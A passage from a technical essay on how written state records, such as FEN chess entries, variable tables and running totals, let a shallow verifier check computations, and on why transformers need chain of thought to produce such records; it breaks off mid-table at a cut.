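A record that contained only the first field would let illegal moves through. The most obvious gap is whose turn it is, but the castling field matters too. Castling moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the other side of it. A player loses the right to castle for good once the king has moved, and loses it on one side once that side's rook has moved. These two games reach the same arrangement of pieces, with White to move:

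- 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nf6 3. Ng1 Ng8
- 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2 Ke7 3. Ke1 Ke8

Two knights moved out and back in the first game, and both kings did so in the second. If White later clears the squares between king and rook, castling is legal only in the first game. The FEN entries differ only in the castling field, which contains KQkq in the first game and a dash in the second.

En passant is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after an enemy pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside the capturing pawn. Again, two games can lead to the same arrangement:

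- 1. e4 a6 2. e5 d5
- 1. e3 d6 2. e4 d5 3. e5 a6

In two chess games, White has a pawn on e5 and Black has one on d5. In the first, Black's pawn has just moved from d7 to d5, so White may capture it en passant. In the second, White may not, because the pawn reached d5 in two separate moves, and Black has made another move since.

The six FEN fields do not record how many times a position has occurred. A player can claim a draw when the same position appears for the third time, and the game ends automatically at the fifth. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) describe each position with 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for the other FEN fields, and deliberately leave out the earlier positions needed to support a repetition claim.

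To settle draws by repetition, the state has to list the earlier positions and how often each has occurred. A count for the current position alone, which a format related to FEN includes as an optional field, is not enough. Suppose two games reach the same position, each for the first time, and the next move leads to a position that has occurred twice before in one game and never in the other. The entries for the two games are identical, but the move allows a draw claim in only one of them. The list can start again after every capture or pawn move, since no earlier position can come back after that. The 75-move rule therefore limits it to about 150 positions.

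A verifier that holds the whole record can check a single claim that a position occurred three times more simply. The generator names the three entries where the position occurred, and the verifier compares only those entries, however far apart they are in the record.

### Variable tables

Merrill and colleagues sketch a version of the cup problem as a Python program. A list contains one 1 and four 0s, and each line of the program swaps two entries. Finding out where the 1 ends up is NC1-hard. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) build a training task from similar programs, with print statements that occasionally reveal some of the variables. They do not print all the variables each time, because a model could then ignore every earlier swap, but a verifier would benefit from being able to do so.

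In programs with more than simple numbers, it is harder to say what "all the variables" means. This one contains a swap and an alias:

```
1  a = [1, 2]
2  b = [3, 4]
3  c = a
4  a, b = b, a
5  c[0] = 9
6  print(b[0])
```

In Python, line 3 makes c a second name, or *alias*, for the list that a refers to, without copying the list. The swap in line 4 exchanges which lists a and b refer to, without changing either list. Now b and c refer to the same list, so when line 5 changes the first entry of c to 9, it changes b as well. The program prints 9.

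A sufficient table records which list each name refers to, and separately what each list contains. Call the two lists L1 and L2.

| After line | a | b | c | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | – | – | [1, 2] | – |
| 2 | L1 | L2 | – | [1, 2] | [3, 4] |
| 3 | L1 | L2 | L1 | [1, 2] | [3, 4] |
| 4 | L2 | L1 | L1 | [1, 2] | [3, 4] |
| 5 | L2 | L1 | L1 | [9, 2] | [3, 4] |

To check line 5, the verifier looks up c in the row for line 4, finds L1, and confirms that only the first entry of L1 has changed.

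Suppose the table contains only the values of the variables. After line 4 it has a = [3, 4], b = [1, 2] and c = [1, 2]. The generator then records that line 5 changes c to [9, 2] and leaves b at [1, 2], so the program prints 1. This step would be correct if line 3 had made a real copy of the list, and the row for line 4 would be the same in that case. A verifier built to allow each line to change only the variable it names will accept this false record and reject the true one. It could find the mistake by going back to line 3, but then the check would no longer be local.

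The table also needs the current line if the program contains loops or branches. For example, a program might set n to 3, subtract 1 while n is greater than 0, and then add 10. The correct values of n are 3, 2, 1, 0, 10. Without line numbers, the record 3, 2, 12 would also pass, because each change matches some line of the program. If each row states which line comes next, the verifier can see that the program was at the loop test with n = 2 and had to subtract 1 again. The six-line program above has no loops or branches, so its row numbers already give the line.

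If a program calls functions, the table must also include the call stack, the list of unfinished calls. Suppose lines 10 and 20 both call the same function with the argument 4. While the function is running, its variables and the current line look the same for both calls. If the table omits the stack, a forged record can show the function being called from line 10 and returning to line 20, skipping everything in between. When a function calls itself, the stack must also keep each unfinished call's variables, since variables in different calls may have the same name. The stack can then grow without limit, and the program no longer fits into the four-level hierarchy.

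Some programs use information that is in neither the code nor the table, such as random numbers or replies from other computer systems. Siems and colleagues give the example of a line that swaps a and b only if a random number is below 0.5. Swapping and not swapping both pass the check, so the soundness proof, which needs a single next state, no longer applies. Writing the random number into the record leaves only one possible next state again. But the number then counts as part of the input, so the verifier needs its own trusted log of it.

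### Running totals

Adding a list of numbers is easier than tracking cups or chess pieces. Merrill and colleagues note that summing n whole numbers, each n bits long, is in TC0, and Huang and colleagues place integer multiplication, division and sorting there too. Theorists doubt that adding a list is NC1-hard, since TC0 and NC1 would then be the same class. The circuit can begin much as Turing did, with gates that count the 1s in every binary column at the same time. This leaves a far shorter list of numbers, which a constant number of further layers can add.

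A total can depend on the order of the entries and still be in TC0. Suppose an account starts empty and can never go below zero, so a withdrawal larger than the balance empties it. Depositing 50 and then withdrawing 50 leaves nothing, while the reverse order leaves 50. But counting withdrawals as negative, the final balance is the largest of zero, the last entry, the sum of the last two entries, and so on up to the sum of all the entries. A TC0 circuit can compute all these sums in parallel and pick the largest.

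So the complexity argument for a state record does not apply to sums, and a fixed-depth transformer might be able to check the total directly. Writing each subtotal still helps in two ways.

When the record includes the subtotals, every comparison becomes a single addition of two numbers, which an AC0 circuit can do. Without them, the check has to add up the whole list, and AC0 circuits can't do this even for a list of 0s and 1s, because it requires counting. Recording the subtotals therefore moves the check from TC0 down to AC0, though both are within the bound for one pass of a transformer.

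Recording intermediate states also lets the verifier find the error. Here is Turing's sum again, with a running total after each number. The last column contains one error.

| Number added | Correct total | Total with a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1374 | 1374 | 1374 |
| 5906 | 7280 | 7280 |
| 6719 | 13999 | 13899 |
| 4337 | 18336 | 18236 |
| 7768 | 26104 | 26004 |

Someone who has only the answer 26004 can add everything up again and find that it is wrong, but will not know why. Someone who also has the subtotals can check each of the five additions and find that only the third is wrong, since 7280 + 6719 is 13999. The last three totals are all too low by 100, so adding 100 to each corrects the record.

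*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* describes a much longer case, with rearrangements of five items. In one run, a system misread only event 278 of 43,687, and all 43,410 states from that point on were wrong. A verifier with the true list of events would have found only one failed comparison.

Checking the subtotals is also stricter than checking only the answer. If a second slip in the last line had added the missing 100 back, the final total would have been right, but two of the comparisons would have failed. A verifier that rejects this record rejects a true answer, which doesn't violate soundness. The generator can still get the answer accepted by writing a correct record.

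### A test for a sufficient state

All the faulty records above fail for the same reason. Two different histories led to the same entry, and the next step should have treated them differently. This gives a general test. Write R(h) for the entry that the record contains after a history h, and hx for that history followed by one more input item x. The recorded state is sufficient if, for any two histories h and h′ with R(h) = R(h′):

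1. the claim is true after both histories or false after both,
2. the same next items are allowed after both, and
3. R(hx) = R(h′x) for every allowed item x.

The third condition means that the current entry and the next item determine the next entry, which the soundness proof required of the update rule. It also means that once two histories share an entry, they share every later entry as long as the same items follow.

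To show that a state is insufficient, it is enough to find two histories that produce the same state but require different results after the same next input. For example, a running average alone is not enough to check the next average. Suppose the average is 10 and the next number is 40. The new average is 20 if there were two numbers before, but 15 if there were five. The record must also include the count or the total.

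Two positions can have the same legal moves but different castling rights. In the two games with the knights and the kings, White has the same legal moves after move 3 because pieces still stand between the king and both rooks. The difference appears only after White moves those pieces out of the way. Walker and Lyons mention a 2025 evaluation by Harang and colleagues that scores a model's chess position by comparing its legal continuations with those of the true position. Such a comparison can miss a wrong castling field if it looks only one move ahead.

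One can show that a state is sufficient by listing everything that each update rule reads. Castling reads the castling field, `c[0] = 9` reads which list `c` refers to, and a return from a function reads the call stack. Everything on the list must be in the recorded state or the trusted input, and the verifier must be able to work out the new value of every recorded field from those two sources.

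The test allows a record to contain more than it needs. FEN fills in the en passant field after every two-square pawn advance, even if no enemy pawn is in position to capture. In the game with the knights, this field therefore contains e6 after 1. e4 e5 and a dash after 3. Ng1 Ng8. FIDE counts the two positions as the same because the player to move and all the possible moves are the same. The extra detail does no harm when a verifier checks single moves, but a verifier that looked for repetitions by comparing these fields exactly would miss this one.

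The detail needed also depends on the claim. The order of all five cups is a sufficient state for any claim about them. If the claim is only about where cup A ends up, its position is also sufficient, because each swap either moves it to a known place or leaves it alone. This reduces the possible states from 120 to five, but checking the claim without a record is still NC1-hard.

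## Why a transformer needs chain of thought to produce the states

For a fixed-depth transformer, writing a state record is at least as hard as solving the original problem. The last entry of a cup record is the final order, so a transformer that could write the record in one pass would also solve the word problem of S5 in one pass. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer can do this at every length. The model therefore has to spread the work over many passes. It can do so with a *chain of thought*, which is text that a language model writes before its answer and can read back as it continues.

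### How writing a token adds depth

A language model produces text one token at a time. It runs a pass over the text so far, chooses one new token, appends it, and runs another pass over the longer text.

Every pass has the same number of layers, and within a pass information only moves upwards. At layer 3, a position can read what other positions had computed by layer 2, but nothing from layer 3 or above. Once a result reaches the top layer, no other position can use it in that pass. But if the model writes the result down as a token, the next pass starts with it at the bottom layer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A model that writes n tokens can carry out n rounds of computation, each building on the one before.

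### One step of the cup record

To write the next order of the cups, the model needs the last order it wrote and the next swap in the list. The last order is the final token in the text so far, so the model can read it directly. To find the next swap, it needs the number of swaps it has already applied.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how attention can keep this count. Take the four swaps from the earlier example (1–2, 2–5, 3–4, 1–5), with a marker in front of them, and suppose the model has written ABCDE, BACDE and BECDA so far. At BECDA, one part of the attention mechanism averages over the marker and the two earlier orders, counting the marker as 1 and each order as 0. The result is 1/3. At each swap in the input, attention averages over the marker and the earlier swaps in the same way, which gives the four swaps 1, 1/2,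 1/3 and 1/4. The next swap to apply is the one with the same fraction as BECDA, so the model applies 3–4.

Attention compares positions by multiplying numbers and giving the most weight to the largest result. If it multiplied the fractions themselves, it would pick the wrong swap, since 1/3 × 1 is larger than 1/3 × 1/3. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore replace each fraction x with the list (x, 1, −x, −1), scaled to length 1. When the model multiplies two such lists entry by entry and adds up the results, it gets 1 if the fractions are equal and less than 1 otherwise.

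The model now has BECDA and the swap 3–4. A small network looks them up in a table of 1,200 combinations and finds BEDCA, which the model writes as its next token. The model repeats this for each remaining swap, then writes one more token giving its verdict on the claim. The same construction works for any machine with a fixed number of states, and so for every regular language.

### What longer chains make possible

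Merrill and Sabharwal extend the construction to Turing machines, using one token for each step of the machine. Each token contains only what changed: the machine's new internal state, the symbols it wrote and the direction each head moved. To read a tape, the model adds up the earlier movements to find the head's position, then looks for the last step that wrote there. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, proofs in this area typically use generated tokens this way, to keep track of a machine's state and tape.

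How much a chain adds depends on its length.

| Tokens written | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | All regular languages, including the cup problem, and anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps |
| About n² | Also whether a route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links |
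| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P, the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time |

The last row is exact because an ordinary program can simulate polynomially many passes in polynomial time.

For chains of about log n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the problems a transformer can solve need at most about log n bits of memory, a class that may be larger than TC0. Li and colleagues lowered this bound to TC0, as did *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). In Li and colleagues' proof, a circuit checks every possible chain in parallel instead of writing one token by token. If each token is one of two symbols, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. For each chain, the circuit tests whether every token is the one the model would have written at that point. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. This works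 as long as the number of possible chains is polynomial in n. A chain of n tokens would require 2^n copies of the test.

The positive results in the table rely on an idealised transformer. Its numbers have about log n bits, and each attention head splits its weight equally among the best-matching positions. The Turing machine result also requires that no position attend to itself. The model can also normalise a selected part of its vectors, which is slightly more general than the usual design. The upper limits hold without these changes.

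Li and colleagues prove that a transformer with a constant number of layers can simulate any circuit of T gates if it writes T tokens, each giving the value of one gate. The numbers inside the model need only a constant number of bits, and its vectors have a length of about log n. At each step, attention retrieves the values of the two gates that feed the next one, and a small network computes the result. The length of the chain depends only on the number of gates, so the circuit can have any depth. Tracking the cups takes a fixed number of gates per swap, so the chain's length is proportional to n.

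This construction stores the circuit's wiring in the model's positional encoding, the numbers that mark each token's position in the text. Each input length has its own circuit, so each length needs its own model. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every length, but the numbers in their construction need more bits as the text grows.

Chains longer than about n tokens add further power. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that some problems can be solved with about n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The same holds for larger token limits and for exponents closer to 1. Their proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, by which Turing machines can solve more problems when given more time, and does not depend on TC0 and NC1 being different. A chain of about n tokens is still enough for the cup problem.

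### Ordinary precision and summaries

The matching method in the cup example becomes fragile in long texts. At the thousandth swap, the correct position scores 1, and its neighbour scores about half a trillionth less. A 32-bit number has roughly seven significant digits, far too few to tell these scores apart. Real models also use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight and would split that weight almost evenly between these two positions.

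Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid the problem by writing positions in binary, so that the values passed between layers are only −1, 0 and 1. This keeps the scores well apart even with softmax attention and rounding. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Their method requires the number of layers and the length of the vectors to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

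The table compares what each construction needs, up to constant factors, to simulate a Turing machine that runs for t steps and uses s cells of tape.

| Construction | Layers | Vector length | Bits per number | Tokens in view | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | constant | constant | log t | t | constant |
| Li and colleagues | constant | log t | constant | t log t | t (log t)² |
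| Brösamle and Eckstein, full chain | log t | log t | log log t | t | (log t)³ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | log s | log s | log log s | s | (log s)³ |

In the version with summaries, the model occasionally writes out a complete snapshot of the machine, discards all earlier text, and continues from the snapshot. Because the snapshot is complete, no later step depends on the discarded text. The snapshot includes the tape, which also holds the input, so summaries save little space in the cup problem. They save much more when a computation runs far longer than its input, as a search often does.

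Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku puzzles. A six-layer model learned the procedure when it could write summaries. Without summaries, a model of the same size did badly on long searches, even though it had trained on puzzles needing up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers solved the problem, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. A larger model that wrote summaries was trained only on puzzles needing at most 4,096 tokens. It solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles, and 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each.

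### Filler tokens add width

If a model writes a thousand dots before answering, it adds as many tokens as a record of a thousand states would, but no depth. The dots are known in advance, so they carry no result from one pass to the next. A single pass over the input and all the dots would give the same answer.

The dots give the model more room for parallel work. Attention compares pairs of positions, so a text of n tokens allows about n² comparisons in each layer. A shallow circuit may need n³ gates or more, and the extra positions can supply the missing capacity. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in AC0 if their numbers have a constant number of bits, and exactly those in TC0 if the number of bits grows at least as fast as log n.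 (Both results assume that one simple procedure constructs the models for all lengths.) Filler can therefore help these models solve problems inside TC0, but not problems outside it.

Repeating layers does add depth. Svete and colleagues show that padded transformers can solve every problem in NC1 (again for circuits that a simple procedure can construct), including the cup problem, if they run the same block of layers about log n times. Such a model could find all the intermediate orders at once, because each one is the result of a shorter list of swaps. So a transformer needs a written chain because its number of layers is fixed.

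### What He and colleagues proved about chains

The theorems so far show that some transformer with a suitable chain can solve the problem. He et al. prove limits that hold for every fixed-depth transformer, however it was trained. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach on it. The ceiling of the A5 word problem is 1/60 for long random inputs, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, while the ceiling for solvable groups is 1.

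Their *necessity* theorem concerns a model whose chain of thought is replaced, after the model writes it, by text that does not depend on it, such as filler or a repetition of the question. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, because its answer depends only on a single pass over the question and the new text, which is a shallow computation.

The *depth* theorem shows that a shallow circuit cannot produce chains that closely resemble the model's own. If the model were given a shallow circuit's chains instead, its accuracy would fall by at most the statistical distance between the two kinds of chain. By the necessity theorem, its accuracy would also be no higher than the ceiling. The distance must therefore be at least the model's original accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that always solves A5, this is about 59/60, out of a maximum of 1.

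This also limits diffusion language models, which write a whole text at once and revise it over several rounds. If the number of rounds is fixed, their computation is still shallow. The number of dependent steps has to grow with the input, although the theorem does not establish how fast.

By the *locality* theorem, a shallow circuit can compute the answer from the question and the chain at least as accurately as the model does, because the model needs only a shallow computation to produce its answer once the chain is complete.

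### Replacing the chain in trained models

He and colleagues tested these predictions by training small transformers to write the running product after each element. On A5, the models were right every time at all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing.

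Another set of models first learned to write the chain only partly, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. On lists of 32 elements, they reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

The accuracy of the models that answered without a chain collapsed on long lists. Models with two layers could compute the running product correctly for only about the first 8 elements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. These limits stayed nearly the same when the list was longer. The models had seen the correct running product at every position during training, so a lack of feedback does not explain the failure.

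The researchers also wrote the A5 problem as a story about rotating an object and gave it to models from Qwen3, a 2025 family of open-weight language models. The prompt included a table of what each rotation does, and the models could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering. The table below gives the accuracy of the largest of these models, which has 32 billion parameters, first with its own chain of thought and then with filler of the same length.

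| Group | 4 rotations | 6 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% / 1% | 37% / 2% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Z60 | 60% / 1% | 32% / 2% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| A4 × Z5 | 65% / 3% | 45% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |

Z60 works like a clock with 60 hours, and A4 × Z5 is a solvable group whose elements do not all commute. Filler lowered accuracy on both groups as much as it did on A5. He and colleagues had expected it to do little harm, because a shallow circuit can find the answer for either group at any length. The models apparently worked through every list one rotation at a time instead of using the available shortcuts.

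A large drop after replacing the chain thus shows that the model relied on it, but not that the task required one. The theory also doesn't rule out a one-pass solution for any of the three groups when there are only four rotations. The small models trained without a chain are better evidence about depth, because they could have learned another method during training.

On mathematics problems, where the ceiling is unknown, replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark. The accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students. Shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points in these tests. This fits the locality theorem, since one sentence often states the answer and the model only has to find it.

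### One pass is enough to check the record

Writing a record therefore requires much more depth than checking it. To write the order of the cups after each of a thousand swaps, a fixed-depth transformer runs about a thousand passes in sequence. A verifier that receives the finished record can make all its comparisons in a single pass.

The generator can do this check. When a language model reads a finished text, it predicts the next token at every position, so one pass is enough to compare all its predictions with the actual tokens. Li and colleagues used this to save time in their experiments. They gave the model the correct chain instead of having it write one, and counted a success only if it predicted every token. This takes about as much arithmetic as writing the chain, but the computer can do it in parallel. The check is not independent, because writing and checking rely on the same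 learned rule.

He and colleagues also built a checker by hand for the A5 problem. It reads a chain that contains the running products followed by many copies of the answer. The checker compares neighbouring entries and outputs the answer if every comparison passes, or a fixed element otherwise. It was right every time on intact chains and 1.5% to 1.8% of the time after the tokens were shuffled.

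A different reader, which picked the most frequent token, was still right every time on the shuffled chains. Shuffling left the answer readable but meant the chain was no longer evidence that the answer was correct.

### Learning to write the states

The theorems show that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal note that training will not necessarily find them, and in several experimental cases it did not.

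A shallow circuit can always find the answer for the solvable group A4 × Z5, but the models that He and colleagues trained to answer without a chain reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128 elements. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest. On S5, with lists of 16 to 64 elements, models trained only on final answers did not even learn whether the result was an odd or an even rearrangement, and training for 120,000 steps did not help. Many models did learn this when they were trained on the correct running product at every position.

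A chain of thought does more than supply extra training targets. Li and colleagues compared transformers that wrote out the intermediate products of permutations in S5 with transformers that were trained on the same products as targets but had to answer in one pass. Only the models that wrote a chain learned the task well. The others mostly stayed around 20% accuracy, which is chance level for guessing a number from 1 to 5.

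Abbe and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the *globality degree*, the number of input tokens a model must combine to get any clue to the answer. To tell whether k chosen bits contain an odd number of 1s, a model must combine all k of them (if k is at most half the input), because any smaller selection reveals nothing. If the model writes the running result after each bit, each new token depends on only two earlier ones. A cup record has the same advantage, since each new order depends only on the previous order and one swap.

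Giving a model space to write is not enough. Abbe and colleagues studied a puzzle in which the model must decide whether certain points lie on the same ring or on separate rings. They proved that, under an idealised form of training, a transformer does no better than guessing on long versions of the puzzle if nobody shows it what to write in its chain. Models trained on worked steps along the ring learned the puzzle easily.

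But those models, which had trained on paths of six steps, failed on paths of twelve, although the rings contained 24 points in both cases. In an ordinary chain, the model can read all its earlier steps, so it may learn patterns that depend on how many there are.

To prevent this, Abbe and colleagues introduced the *inductive scratchpad*. The model writes a state, followed by a separator, and then computes the next state from the question and that state alone. The software hides all earlier states and renumbers the positions, so the model's input has the same form at the hundredth step as at the second. If Q is the question and g is the rule the model learns, each step has the form s[k] = g(Q, s[k−1]). A local check also needs this form, because everything used to produce a state is in the question or the previous entry.

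With this change, the models could follow the longer paths on the ring. On the parity task, models trained on up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55. On addition problems, they generalized from 10 digits to 18, or from 4 digits to 26 when the numbers were written in a less natural format.

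## How many intermediate states must be written

A full record of a thousand cup swaps contains a thousand orders of the cups besides the starting one. Writing fewer states would save time and give the generator fewer chances to make a mistake. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises an argument that accuracy first rises as a chain of thought gets longer and then falls as errors build up.

The *spacing*, k, is the number of computation steps between two consecutive written states. A record of n steps contains about n/k states, and each comparison covers k steps. At k = 1 the record is complete, and at k = n it contains only the start and the claim. The soundness proof still works if it moves forward k steps at a time, as long as the verifier can determine the state k steps later.

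The generator's limit on spacing determines how many states it has to write. Even a generator that has written every state can delete most of them before it hands over the record, as long as the spacing between the remaining states stays within the verifier's limit.

### How large a gap the verifier can bridge

A constant-depth circuit can check a block of k moves by looking up the whole block in a table. Suppose each move can be any element of S5. There are 120^k lists of k elements, and the table has one row for each, giving the product. A second, much smaller lookup applies this product to the recorded order. If the circuit can spend n^c gates on each table, then

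120^k ≤ n^c, so k ≤ c ln n / ln 120.

For n = 1,000,000 and c = 2, the right-hand side is about 5.8, so k can be 5. The table then has about 25 billion rows. A sixth element would bring it to three trillion, over the limit of one trillion. The spacing grows slowly, doubling only when n is squared. If every move is one of the ten swaps, the table needs only 10^k rows, and k can be 12.

Extra depth helps more than a bigger table. One layer of tables can replace each group of five elements with its product, and a second layer can do the same to the results, so two layers cover 25 elements, three cover 125 and four cover 625. In general, d layers of tables for about log n elements each can handle blocks of about (log n)^d elements, and the depth stays constant as long as d does. A circuit can also use more layers of smaller tables. For example, a table for two elements of S5 has 14,400 rows,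 and six layers of such tables cover 64 elements.

This method can't handle blocks of √n elements, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, no other constant-depth method can either. A circuit whose size is polynomial in n is also polynomial in √n, so a verifier that could check such blocks could solve the word problem of S5 on lists of length √n at constant depth and polynomial size. The same argument rules out blocks whose length is any fixed power of n, even n^0.01. Under that assumption, the widest spacing a fixed-depth verifier can handle on the cup problem lies between the powers of log n and the powers of n.

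Solvable groups have no such limit, since a TC0 verifier needs no intermediate states for them.

Beyersdorff and colleagues use spaced records for another reason. Their circuit must output a theorem even if a block of the proof contains an error, so it replaces that block, which must be long enough to hold the replacement. For example, a machine can recognise strings that contain 111 with four states, for zero, one, two or three 1s in a row, and it never leaves the last state. The proof gives a string and the machine's state after every three symbols. If a block doesn't fit the states on either side of it, the circuit outputs 111 instead, which makes the string valid whatever the other blocks contain.

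In this construction k is one less than the number of states in the machine, which gives enough steps to reach a permanent accepting state. A related construction works for machines in which every state can lead to every other, as with the cups. In that construction, the replacement block leads to the next state in the record. Both use a constant spacing, which keeps the circuit in NC0.

### Why hard attention needs a long chain

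Writing a spaced record is harder than checking one, at least for some transformers. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) study models in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. They prove that such a model, with a fixed number of layers and heads, needs a chain of thought of length proportional to n to find the parity of n bits (whether the number of 1s is odd or even).

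The theorem doesn't assume that TC0 and NC1 are different. It allows a different model for every input length, vectors of any length, and an unlimited vocabulary for the chain. A single token could therefore stand for a long list of states, but the model would still need just as many tokens.

This claim needs a proof even though a head reads only one position at a time, because the whole input can influence which position the head reads. For example, one head can check whether a string contains a 0 by attending to a 0 if there is one. The model then needs no chain, even though the answer can depend on any bit. The proof has to show that no such method works for parity.

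It does this by fixing a small share of the input bits so that every value the model computes while reading the input depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with n. A probabilistic argument, which extends a 2020 result by Michael Hahn, shows that this is possible.

The proof then goes through the chain one token at a time. For each head, it finds the position that could get the highest score under any setting of the free bits, and fixes up to c more bits so that this position gets that score. The head then attends to that position and retrieves the same value for every setting of the remaining free bits. With H heads in each of L layers, fixing one chain token takes at most c × H × L bits.

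Suppose c is 10 and the model has two layers with two heads each, so that each token uses up at most 40 bits. If 900,000 bits of a million-bit input are still free after the first step, a chain of 10,000 tokens uses up at most 400,000 of them. The chain and the answer are then the same for every setting of the other 500,000. But flipping any one of those bits changes the parity, so the model is wrong on half of these inputs. To avoid this, its chain would need at least 22,500 tokens. The theorem therefore rules out a spacing that grows with the input, but not some constant spacing (about 44 in this example).

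The argument also applies to the cups, because changing any single swap changes the final order. More generally, Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer needs no chain for regular languages in AC0, but needs one of linear length for all other regular languages. They also prove linear bounds for finding the median of a list and the middle digit of a product, both of which are in TC0.

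The experiments used ordinary attention because no efficient way to train hard attention exists. Small transformers with two layers and two heads were trained to find the parity of up to 500 bits, using chains that gave the running parity only after every k-th bit. They succeeded when k was at most about 3, whatever the length of the input. On a second task, finding a median by listing the smaller numbers in order, models that wrote the full list always succeeded, but some failed when the chain skipped every second number.

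Chains of dots did much worse. Amiri and colleagues prove that a hard-attention transformer that writes only dots before its answer needs more than polynomially many to compute parity. With polynomially many, the final pass would be an AC0 circuit for parity, which cannot exist.

An exponential number of dots is enough to compute parity, because the dots can serve as a lookup table. For 20 bits, the model writes 1,048,576 dots, one for each possible input, whereas 20 running parities would be enough. At each dot, a head checks whether any input bit differs from the string assigned to that dot. Exactly one dot's string matches the input, and the last position reads the parity stored for that dot.

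### Why the two limits differ

The verifier's limit describes circuits, where a gate can be wired to any inputs. A circuit can have more wires when n is larger, so its blocks can grow. A hard-attention transformer has to bring all k elements to one position before it can use a table for them, and with a fixed number of heads and layers, it can collect only a fixed number of elements this way.

Ordinary attention is less restricted than hard attention. One head can count by averaging over the whole input, and a transformer with suitable weights can compute parity in a single pass. The linear bound therefore does not hold for ordinary transformers on parity.

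Amiri and colleagues argue that it still describes what happens in practice. They rely on a 2024 result by Hahn and Rofin about functions whose output changes when almost any single input bit flips. On long inputs, a transformer can compute such functions only if its weights are very finely tuned, and training rarely finds such weights. Researchers do not yet know whether some realistic kind of transformer can both express and learn a chain of less than linear length.

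For A5, He and colleagues conjecture that a transformer with numbers of logarithmic precision needs at least about n/log n tokens for its accuracy to approach 100%. That is a spacing of about log n, the same as for a single lookup table. A deeper model might be able to use a wider spacing by stacking tables if the length of its vectors can grow polynomially with the input, so the conjecture seems more likely to hold for models with shorter vectors.

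### Models that wrote every second product

He and colleagues tested spaced chains on A5 with four-layer transformers and lists of 16 to 128 elements. Some chains contained every running product, others every second one, every fourth one and so on, and all ended with the answer. Models that wrote every product were always right. The rest did no better than guessing, even those that wrote every second product.

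Lack of depth can't be the reason, because the four-layer models that answered without a chain could track the running product for about 30 elements. A model with enough layers to multiply 30 elements in one pass also has enough to multiply a recorded product by two more elements.

He and colleagues do not explain the contrast, but their appendix points to a difference in training. The models that tracked 30 elements had the correct running product as a target at every position. The early targets were easy, since the first product is just the first element and each later product adds one more. Models with spaced chains were not trained on the products in between.

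Other models trained with only the final answer as a target learned nothing, even on lists of eight elements from the clock-like group Z60. Models trained with a target at every position solved that task. So the spaced chains probably failed because training did not find a solution that the architecture allows.

If the model writes every k-th product, each written product depends on k + 1 tokens: the previous written product and the k new elements. Without any one of these tokens, all 60 answers remain equally likely, so using only some of them is no better than guessing. Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty with the globality degree.

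The number of combinations to learn seems to matter less. For A5 with a spacing of 1, there are 3,600 combinations of a product and an element, and models learned them all. Parity with a spacing of 10 has only 2,048 combinations of eleven bits, but Amiri and colleagues' models could learn parity only up to a spacing of about 3. The two experiments used models of different sizes, so this comparison is only suggestive.

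In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on the error of an idealised learner for parity. The learner prefers small weights and solutions that still work after small changes to the weights. The bound grows linearly with input length if the model writes every running parity, and exponentially if it answers in one pass. Because this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that learning in one pass must fail.

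Their experiments fit the pattern, though. They trained small transformers on functions built from parities of a few bits each. The largest parities they could get to work had five bits, and those took many times longer than parities of four or fewer. With a spacing of 3, each step of a parity chain combines four bits.

A generator may therefore have to write every state as it computes, even when the verifier needs only one in five or one in twenty-five.

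### Tree-shaped records

A record can replace running products with the product of each pair of neighbouring moves, then of each group of four, then of eight, until one entry covers the whole list. Here is such a record for the swaps 1–2, 2–5, 3–4 and 1–5, with each entry showing what its moves would do to the row ABCDE.

| Stretch | Result when applied to ABCDE |
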